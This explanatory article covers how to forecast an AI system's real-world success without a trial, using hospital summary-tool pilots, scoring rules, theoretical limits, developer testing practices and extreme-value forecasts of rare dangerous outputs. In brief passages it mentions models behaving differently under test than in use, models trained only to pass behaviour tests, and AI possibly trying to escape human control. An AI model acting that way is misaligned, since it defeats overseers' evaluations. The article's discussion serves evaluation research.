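# Predicting whether an AI system will succeed in a new setting without trying it there

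## What counts as predicting success without a test

Predicting whether an AI system will succeed in a new setting means estimating, before anyone runs it there, how well it will do the work people want from it. The question comes up whenever an organisation considers a system that has done well elsewhere. Most organisations try the system to find out, because there is no accepted theory for predicting the result. Researchers have proposed alternatives to a trial, including extrapolating from test scores, inspecting the trained model and asking experts for a forecast, but they disagree about how far to trust any of them.

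In August 2025 the executives of Stanford Medicine, an academic medical centre in California, had to decide whether to open a tool called ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers. ChatEHR, built by their staff, gives a patient's record to a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to requests) so that clinicians can request a summary or ask questions about the patient. About 150 people had used it in a pilot. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence. The project team compared the 447 summaries in July's pilot conversations with the underlying records. The summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each, of which 0.74 had no basis in the record and 1.75 contradicted it. The executives approved the rollout, which began on 9 September. The pilot was a good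 guide on this measure, since a sample of 719 summaries from the next twelve weeks averaged 2.33 unsupported claims.

### System, setting, success indicator, trial

The *system* in this decision includes the language model, its instructions, tools and settings, and the surrounding software, or harness, which gives the model its inputs and carries out its actions. Changing any of these can change the result, sometimes by a lot. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, or items, with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Its items are two-dimensional puzzle games. ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.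 A forecast for GPT-6 Astra therefore needs to specify the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to one setting that keeps the model's previous reasoning available and another, compaction, that condenses a long history so that work can continue.

The *setting* is the tasks, inputs, users and surroundings in which the system will work. Before ChatEHR's interface existed, Stanford ran two smaller pilots of automated summaries. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, the tool prepared histories of 29 patients for three physicians, and reviewers found two-thirds of the summaries usable. In the second pilot, which produced shift summaries for nurses, only one-eighth were usable. The pilots used different instructions as well as different records and readers, so the gap does not come from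 the setting alone. Even so, using the clinic's figure to predict the nurses' result would have led to a large overestimate.

A *success indicator* is the measurable outcome that somebody wants to predict. Stanford tested another tool, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, with 11 physicians over ten weeks. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the physicians reported omissions in 25% of 100 drafts, inaccuracies in 20% and invented information in 2%. They believed that the tool saved them more than ten minutes a summary, but time logs showed a saving of at most three. Their burnout scores still fell. Whether the tool succeeded depends on which of these outcomes the hospital had in mind. The count of unsupported claims in the ChatEHR pilot would not detect a summary that left out a vital fact. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated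 artificial intelligence chart review* draws on 147 sets of comments from ten physicians, in which missing and confusing information came up more often than invented information.

A *trial* means running the system in the setting, or in a close copy of it, and recording the outcome. How close the copy must be is a matter of judgement. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. Clinicians who did not know which was which gave both versions a median total of 14 out of 15, although both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the machine's in 85.3%. The tool ran inside the hospital's own record system on its own patients, but the study switched off editing. In live use physicians must review and edit the draft, so the result applies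 to the draft and not to the letter the hospital sends. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, physicians rated the machine's one-line summaries above those of their colleagues, but the paper still calls for validation in live work before any hospital considers deployment.

A forecaster predicts success without a test when nobody has yet run the system in the new setting or a close copy of it, even if the system has run many times elsewhere.

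### A second predictor

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. An item *i*, a system *s* and a user *u* together produce an outcome *V*, the success indicator, which may be 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor, called an assessor, takes in features of the item, the system and the user and returns an estimated probability of success, written p̂(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*). The assessor may be a person, a statistical model or the system itself. It does not need to predict what the system will do. For example, nobody can predict every turn a self-driving car will take, but a passenger only wants to know whether it will arrive safely.

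Zhou and colleagues' main illustration is a set of six imaginary systems, A to F, that drive cars and each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. The usual way of comparing systems would rate them equal, but they fail in different conditions. For system A, the windingness of the road alone predicts failure well, and for system B, fog does. Predicting failure for C or D requires both features. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in either feature, if they follow a pattern at all. The owner of car A can raise its success rate far above 62.5% by avoiding winding roads, but the owner of car F has no such option. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is better. They call the region where an assessor can reliably forecast good results the system's *validity envelope*.

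They define the unpredictability of a system as the lowest average error that any assessor in a chosen family can reach:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v* ) ]

Here F is the family of assessors considered (for example, all simple formulas that use at most two features), *v* is the actual outcome, S is a penalty for the distance between forecast and outcome, and E is the average over the items, systems and users in the setting. Unpredictability in this sense depends on the system, the setting and the available assessors. Car E may look erratic to a forecaster who knows only the road and fog, but quite regular to one who also knows the hour of the day.

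Under this definition, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, an awkward consequence that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They imagine a program that routes consumer complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one, so its accuracy is zero and an assessor can forecast every outcome. Predictability is therefore worth having only alongside a decent rate of success. They put the predictability of a router that picks at random at 0.20, which is harder to accept because a forecaster who answered "wrong" every time would be right four times in five.

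In an experiment on data wrangling, the chore of putting messy data into a uniform format, researchers trained a small assessor on the past results of four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model. Rejecting every item that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2% of all items to 69.2% of those that remained. The assessor made its predictions before the language model ran on the item, but it had learned from many earlier runs on the same kind of task, a record that a hospital ward that has never used a summary tool does not have.

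### Evidence short of a trial

Forecasts differ most in their evidence, so it helps to order them by how close that evidence comes to a trial. The furthest from a trial rely on a description alone. For example, a hospital might describe a tool and the ward's work to an expert or another language model, then ask how often the tool's summaries will be sound. Nobody runs any tests for this forecast, although the forecaster's general knowledge of AI systems comes from somebody's experience of running them.

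A prediction can also draw on the system's results elsewhere. At Stanford, early results from MedHELM, a set of 37 medical benchmarks, helped the team choose models for ChatEHR. Shah and colleagues add that no set of benchmarks can anticipate every later use of such a tool. Some prediction methods use raw scores from other tests, while others first rate how much of each ability a task demands.

Another kind of evidence is the system's internals, meaning the numbers inside the trained model and the activity they produce. Many buyers cannot get this evidence. At the Dutch hospital, the record vendor chose the model and kept the exact instructions secret, so the researchers could not publish the wording or look inside the model. Reading a model's activity on an input also requires running the model on that input, at least partway.

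A few trials in the setting come next, such as those with the 29 patients in the Stanford clinic, followed by a full trial, such as the six-month ChatEHR pilot. Small trials still require a lot of prediction, since somebody must extend the result to other patients and staff. A full trial also requires prediction, in a weaker sense. The executives who approved ChatEHR were predicting that thousands of new users would resemble the first 150.

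Most methods that researchers call predictive fall in the middle of this range and run the system somewhere. The data-wrangling assessor learned from the systems' past answers. A system that estimates its own chance of success usually has to process the item first. GPT-3's estimates were slightly better than the assessor's but required a run for every item. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power, can use runs of other models to forecast the error of a model that nobody has built yet. These methods avoid the trial in the new setting, which in a hospital may be the expensive and dangerous part. Whether evidence from elsewhere is good enough to replace that trial is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from method to method.

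### Averages, items, rankings and rare failures

Forecasters also predict different things, and being able to predict one doesn't mean being able to predict the others. The ChatEHR pilot predicted an *average*, the number of unsupported claims per summary. That is enough for an executive deciding whether to buy, but of little use to a physician at a bedside, who needs to know whether *one item*, this summary of this patient, is sound. In the pilot, 44% of summaries contained at most one unsupported claim, and the physician can't tell from the average whether the summary on the screen is one of them. Item forecasts are more ambitious because good ones can be added up into an average, which can't be split back into items.

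Predicting a *ranking of systems* is less demanding than predicting their error rates. A hospital with 18 models to choose from, as Stanford had on an earlier platform, may only need to know which is best. If every model makes more errors on the ward than on the benchmark, a forecast of error rates based on the benchmark will be wrong, but the ranking may still be correct.

*Rare failures* are the hardest to predict. In the chart-review study, one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" where the record had "moderate". The error could lead to the wrong treatment but would barely change an average score. Zhou and colleagues note that modelling rare events takes more than extrapolating from a mean.

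### Scoring the forecasts

A single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was right or wrong, so judging its quality requires many outcomes. One requirement is *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the summaries that a forecaster gives an 80% chance of being sound should turn out sound. Calibration isn't enough on its own, because someone who announced 62.5% before every journey of the six imaginary cars would be perfectly calibrated but would never tell a safe journey from a dangerous one.

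The *Brier score* catches this weakness. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster states, for each of four patients, the probability that the summary will contain no unsupported claim:

| Patient | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
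| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.45, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of about 0.11. A forecaster who said one half every time would score 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the forecast for the third patient had been 0.95, the score would have risen to about 0.248, almost as bad as saying one half every time. The person who says 62.5% before every car journey can expect a score of about 0.234, while a forecaster who knew the roads could do far better with car A.

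Zhou and colleagues report forecasts of success and failure for the entrants in the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest in which artificial agents navigate simulated arenas. Using the overall success rate for every agent and task gave a Brier score of 0.248, hardly better than always predicting a 50% chance of success. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176. Adding three features of the task (the size, distance and position of the reward) lowered it to 0.154, and using every recorded feature lowered it to 0.148. Most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was attempting the task, and the task's features added a smaller gain.

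A Brier score, where lower is better, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system succeeds. If each case has a 70% chance of success and nothing distinguishes one case from another, even the best possible forecaster scores 0.21 on average. When failures are rare, a good score can be misleading. If one summary in a thousand is harmful, a forecaster who rules out harm every time scores 0.001 but gives no warning of the harmful summary.

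A good score also applies only to the kind of cases on which the forecaster was tested. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it, and it can make both the system and the assessor less reliable. An assessor that scored 0.11 on the clinic's patient histories might score far worse on the nurses' shift summaries, and no one could tell from the clinic's figures.

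## The case for trying it

Stanford's executives had benchmark results for the models behind ChatEHR, but they opened the tool to thousands of clinicians only after a six-month pilot. Supporters of trials would call this the right order, because they think a trial is the only dependable way to learn how well a system will do in a setting. Some argue that prediction without a trial is impossible in principle. Other arguments are practical, based on how little a trial often costs and how little theory there is to replace it.

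### A theory as large as the network

A neural network, the kind of program inside every large language model, passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection, and a large model has billions of weights. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that this makes it impossible to predict a network's behaviour without running it. Engineers normally have an input-output theory of a device, which predicts its output for any input. They test the device mainly to confirm the theory, then rely on the theory for cases they haven't tested. A steam locomotive, for example, is complicated, but it very rarely leaves its rails, so its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches.

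Worden contrasts this with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if 120 test multiplications all give the right answer, the next one could be wrong, because no rule connects the entries. A pocket calculator that passes the same tests deserves more trust, since its designers can prove that its method works for any pair of numbers. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table. An exact theory of it would be a list of its weights, and the only way to predict anything from that list is to calculate what the weights do to a particular input, which amounts to running the network. Further training doesn't help, because the theory must then cover the extra training too.

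The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has a more general idea, *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by carrying out its steps. Even very simple programs can appear to be irreducible. One example is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram connects machine learning and biological evolution to irreducibility. If a trained network is irreducible, predicting its exact output takes at least as much work as running it.

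The usual reply is that a forecaster rarely needs the exact output. Nobody can track the roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air at room temperature, but a physicist can calculate the pressure from the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules, because pressure is an average over so many collisions that their irregularities cancel out. Success rates are averages too. Nobody could have predicted in July 2025 what ChatEHR would write about a particular patient in October, but the pilot's average number of unsupported claims predicted the later average well.

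The same reply weakens the example of the multiplication table. If the 120 test cases are a random sample of the multiplications people will ask for, an error rate much above 2.5% is unlikely, wherever the table came from. Worden answers that a tiny change in the input may completely change a network's output, so unsafe cases can lie right next to tested ones. This is a serious worry for rare failures and for users whose requests differ from the sample, but less so for average performance when the requests stay the same.

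The comparison with gas has a weakness. Physicists know which few quantities determine a gas's pressure, and the same law holds when they move the gas to another container. Nobody has identified the quantities that determine how often a summary tool will succeed on a new ward. The reply therefore removes an obstacle to predicting success rates but doesn't supply a method.

Worden's argument also counts against trials. If it is right, passing a test shows only that the network passed that test, so a pilot with 150 people would provide no evidence about the next user. Worden therefore recommends enclosing the network in a guardrail, a system that can veto harmful outputs and is simple enough for engineers to have a theory of it. Anyone who relies on trials has to reject Worden's claim about tests and accept that success carries over from tested cases to similar untested ones. They then disagree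 with other forecasters only about how similar the cases must be.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether that program always multiplies correctly. His theorem also covers "never recommends a lethal dose" and every other property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack.

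The proof shows that such a procedure could be used to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do. Suppose somebody had a procedure for recognising every program that multiplies correctly. For any program P and any input x, they could write a new program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then multiplies two numbers the user types in. The new program multiplies correctly if P stops on x, and otherwise never reaches the multiplication. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, so the procedure cannot exist.

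The theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. Supporters of trial take it to mean that inspecting a system can't replace running it, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as the designers of a calculator do. The theorem also depends on programs that may run for ever. A language model with a cap on the length of its input and its reply always stops, so in principle somebody could check it on every possible input. In practice there are far too many. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ requests that are ten fragments long. An agent, a system that takes actions on its own over many steps, is closer to the theorem's unrestricted programs if it can write files and run its own code for days, although its operators can limit its running time.

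Proofs about a narrower range of inputs are more practical. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) cites methods that certify that a network will withstand any change to its input up to a certain size, and others that prove safety conditions for machines a network controls. Nguyen says these methods are hard to scale up to modern networks, or work only where people can state exactly what counts as correct. The second limit excludes tasks such as summarizing a patient's history, because nobody has an exact definition of a sound summary.

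Rice's theorem gives trials no advantage, because a trial is also a procedure, and no finite number of runs can establish that a program is right on every one of infinitely many inputs. Trials can only show that the program is sometimes wrong, by finding an error. The theorem limits certainty about every case, which neither the executives at Stanford nor most other buyers were asking for.

### No free lunch

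The third theoretical argument comes from the study of learning. In 1996 David Wolpert proved the first of the no-free-lunch theorems. He showed that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods have the same average error on cases they have not seen. A forecaster is also a learner, who studies where a system has succeeded and tries to infer where it will succeed next.

Suppose a summary tool has worked on three wards and a hospital wants to know whether it will work on a fourth. There are 16 possible patterns of success and failure across four wards, and only two match the record so far, one where the tool succeeds on the fourth ward and one where it fails. If all patterns are equally likely, the three successes don't help predict the result on the fourth ward, and a forecaster who predicts success will do no better than one who predicts failure. A longer record doesn't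 help, because even after a hundred successes two patterns remain, one for each outcome on the next ward.

This argument is weak because it assumes that all patterns are equally likely. Wards in the same hospital share record software, medical vocabulary and often staff, so a system tends to get similar results in similar wards. Forecasts for the AnimalAI Olympics improved a lot once they used each agent's own success rate, which would be very unlikely if past results carried no information about other tasks.

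If this argument ruled out prediction, it would also rule out learning from trials, as Worden's would, because the first 150 users of ChatEHR would also provide no evidence about the next 7,000. It does establish that every forecast depends on an assumption about which settings resemble each other, and that the record of successes alone can't supply this assumption. The assumption can easily be wrong, as it might have been for anyone at Stanford who expected the nurses' summaries to turn out as well as the clinic's.

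### A shortage of predictive theories

None of these arguments shows that prediction is impossible, but the more modest claim that very few people can do it yet is harder to dismiss. Nguyen, who works at the AI company Google DeepMind, defends a version of this claim. A neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so there is no hidden physical mechanism to discover. But the mathematics involves up to trillions of parameters in deeply nested functions, and the data are too messy to fit the simple assumptions that theorists need for their proofs.

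Researchers have found many regularities. For example, more computing power tends to improve performance, and a model that trains on new data tends to forget some of what it learned before. But Nguyen points out that such findings typically hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which applies both to objects at the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit. Nguyen allows for a few exceptions, including scaling laws and theories about networks of infinite width. These networks are much simpler to analyse, and the theories have helped researchers predict how the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training, should change as a model grows. Scaling laws and these theories both make predictions about training, but a hospital couldn't use either to predict whether nurses will be able to use a summary.

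The theories that a buyer would want are missing. According to Nguyen, existing theory often can't specify in advance when a network will remain reliable, and there is no generally robust way to tell when an input is too different from the training data. Developers therefore test and monitor their systems to make up for what they don't understand. Aeronautical engineers also test, but within limits that theory has already set. Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors often rely on treatments whose mechanisms they only partly understand.

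Nguyen doesn't expect this to last forever. Earlier rule-based AI programs were easy to trace step by step, although they worked badly outside narrow conditions, and some researchers think a scientific theory of deep learning is now emerging. The argument therefore supports relying on trials in 2026, but it would weaken with each theory that correctly predicted how AI systems perform in use.

### What a trial is worth

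Trials also have a straightforward economic advantage, which a small example makes clear. Suppose that a hospital thinks a tool has a 0.7 probability of success. Success would be worth 100, in whatever unit the hospital prefers, and failure would cost 200. Not deploying the tool is worth nothing either way. If the hospital deploys it without a trial, the average result is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

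If a perfect trial reveals the outcome first, the hospital deploys the tool only when it will succeed, and the average result is

0.7 × 100 = 70.

The trial is therefore worth up to 60, six times what the project is worth without it. All of that value comes from avoiding the 30% of cases that would end in a costly failure.

Real trials sometimes give the wrong verdict. The table shows what happens when trials are right only some of the time, assuming they are equally accurate for tools that would succeed and tools that would fail, and that the hospital follows the verdict.

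| Chance that the verdict is right | Average result | Worth of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 60 |
| 90% | 57 | 47 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| 60% | 18 | 8 |

Even a fairly inaccurate trial is worth something, because the hospital's decision is close and a failure is expensive. But if its accuracy is below about 54%, the trial is worthless, since the hospital would do better to deploy the tool whatever the result.

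A trial's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including any harm the tool does during the trial. If a failure in the trial did the full damage of 200, the expected harm would be 0.3 × 200 = 60, which equals the value of a perfect trial. Trials make sense because a failure in a trial usually does much less harm than a failure in full use. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, a pilot on the scale of ChatEHR's, with 150 users before a rollout to 7,000, would cause about 1.3 in expected harm in this example and also take staff time. The assumption of proportional harm fails for a tool that could cause a disaster with its first user.

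A forecast can reduce the need for a trial. If the hospital had good reason to put the probability of success at 0.95, a perfect trial would be worth only 10, and at 0.05 only 5. Trials are worth most in this example when the probability is close to two-thirds, the point at which deploying the tool and not deploying it are equally attractive. A forecaster who could reliably move the hospital's estimate away from that point would save it a lot of testing. But it is hard to know whether a forecaster is reliable, and the evidence has to come from comparing earlier forecasts with what happened.

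### How developers test in 2026

Leading AI companies act much as supporters of testing a system by trying it would recommend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ, but they commonly set when and how often the company must evaluate its models, such as during training and before and after deployment.

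OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses its models for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that stand in for a dangerous ability and compares the results with levels it chose beforehand. Some of these tests can help rule the ability out, but a model that passes them doesn't necessarily have it. The company then also considers expert opinion, slower outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or techniques may later reveal more. After release, OpenAI uses automated classifiers and human reviewers to look for misuse. It considers this monitoring more suitable than testing before release for some risks, such as election interference.

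Companies also widen access in stages, so that each stage serves as a trial for the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a sequence in which the company first does research in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, then has staff use the model under close monitoring, and only later releases it to outsiders. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which developers describe their safety practices, likewise describes combining risk assessment before deployment with monitoring in the product.

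OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company doesn't rely on tests alone because test conditions never perfectly match real use, and no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. When staff began using a model that could work on its own for very long periods, they saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and restored limited access with stronger safeguards. This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that earlier tests miss.

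OpenAI also needed further tests to find out what another of its models, Astra, could do, even though it had trained the model and had all its weights. It first judged that Astra might reach the "Critical" level on its scale of cybersecurity ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations before concluding that the model did reach that level.

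Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. It objects that some of the worst failures may happen much earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many risks also depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and outsiders can't assess that monitoring or those procedures from the model alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside OpenAI.

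Testing is often much less thorough elsewhere. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), writing about AI in government and business, find that organisations often judge systems by fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short tests that reveal little about real use. They argue for continuing evaluation and think American public law already provides much of the authority for it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that software teams without a systematic way to evaluate a system react to signals from their users.

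### The call for a science of evaluations

If trials are the best guide available, their quality matters a great deal. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, judge current methods insufficient for predicting how systems will perform in real use. It is often doubtful whether fixed benchmarks measure what people want to know, and testing each case separately takes too much work on a large scale.

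Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* had made a related appeal in early 2024. It cited a finding that subtle changes in prompt formatting could shift the accuracy of some language models by up to 76 percentage points. When results are that fragile, even those from a careful trial may not hold for a slightly different version of the same system. Apollo Research compared the field to aviation, where pioneers first tried to get aircraft to fly reliably at all, and detailed safety standards backed by statistical analysis came only after about 1960. With a mature science of evaluation, researchers could tell how much of the range of possible inputs a test covers, and whether a bad outcome has a probability below, say, one in 10,000 in normal use. They would also know how accurately tests of current systems predict the behaviour of future ones.

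One reader of the post questioned the comparison with aviation. An aircraft maker has to show that a plane can safely fly at least a certain distance, while people who test AI for dangerous abilities often want to know the most a system could do. The aircraft maker's claim is much easier to establish by trial, because a successful flight demonstrates it directly. A failed attempt to get dangerous behaviour out of a model may only mean the testers didn't try the right method. The hospital's question about a summary tool is more like the aircraft maker's, at least for average performance.

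Methods for evaluating AI systems were still underdeveloped in 2026. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing methods are a poor fit for agents, which pursue open-ended goals over long periods while interacting with users. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

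*Safety cases* are structured arguments, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes them as an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

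## What trials cannot establish

Even with better evaluation methods, trials can't answer some questions. A pilot may be too small to include a rare failure, people may later use the system in ways that nobody tried, and a model may behave differently in a test than in actual use. Some failures are also too serious to risk causing even once in a trial.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a hospital checks 300 summaries and finds no dangerous error in any of them. The true rate of dangerous errors could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If each summary has the same probability *p* of containing such an error, independently of the others, the probability that *n* summaries are all free of one is

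(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A higher *p* makes a clean record less likely. To find the highest *p* that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure, so the bound for 300 clean summaries is 1%. The 95% means that a tool with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean summaries at most 5% of the time. The probability that this tool's failure rate is below 1% also depends on what the hospital knew about it before the trials.

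Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. If each of ChatEHR's 150 pilot users had asked for ten summaries a day, they would have needed about five and a half years to produce 3 million, and someone would have had to check every one. After the rollout, 7,000 users would produce 3 million in about six weeks at the same pace. A one-in-a-million failure, which a six-month pilot would probably miss, would then occur about every two weeks.

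The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred summaries of similar patients from one clinic may all succeed for the same reason, and would then provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A flight-critical component of a commercial aircraft should have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years in the air. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers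 fix bugs, still require excessive testing.

In fault-tolerant software, separate teams write several versions of a program so that one can make up for another's mistakes. The failure rate should be very low if the versions fail independently. But at such low rates, nobody can confirm that independence by testing, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

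The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take almost 14 years to drive that far. Showing that the cars are slightly better than human drivers takes far more miles, because the test must distinguish two similar rates. The report concludes that test-driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence of safety before release. A commercial fleet of thousands of cars collects miles much faster,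 but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

One objection is that this reasoning ignores everything engineers know about a car except its mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asks instead how much driving can add to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose that a new car either causes practically no fatal crashes or causes one every 10 million miles. After 30 million miles without a death, an engineer who first thought the two equally likely should be about 95% confident that the car is the safe kind. An engineer who began 90% confident should now be more than 99% confident. Earlier evidence therefore reduces how much testing people need, but the contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. For a language model, the earlier evidence would have to come from the kind of theory that Nguyen found mostly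 missing.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each trial ended in failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more out of a small test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may lead to a refusal on most attempts and to dangerous instructions on a few. The probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour is its *elicitation probability*. Researchers can estimate it by generating many replies to the same request. For one exact reply, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

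Much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger collection of requests will tend to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern when each probability is expressed as a power of ten and the exponent's minus sign is dropped, so that one in 10,000 becomes 4 and one in 1,000 becomes 3. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies this figure for the worst requests by roughly the same factor.

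For example, suppose a test shows that the worst of 100 requests typically has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 1,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability has fallen from 4 to 3, so the forecast multiplies it by three-quarters for each further tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Figure | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
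|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

In the test, no request produced dangerous instructions in more than 1 of every 1,000 attempts, but among 100,000 requests, the forecaster should expect to find one that does so in about 1 of every 50 attempts.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that a transformed version of the elicitation probabilities follows one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution. If this assumption holds, the worst cases lie on a straight line on a suitable graph. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in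 the test and then extend it.

One test of the method used requests, written by another language model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests using 100 to 1,000 requests, 72% were that accurate. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ones.

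A forecast that is off by a factor of ten would be useless for setting an insurance premium. The error matters less to a developer who wants to know whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in ten million, which a test of 900 requests with no failures can't show. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues generated complete replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

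Many small risks can also add up. If each of 10,000 requests has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk can be high even when no single request is especially dangerous, and they can forecast it from the same line.

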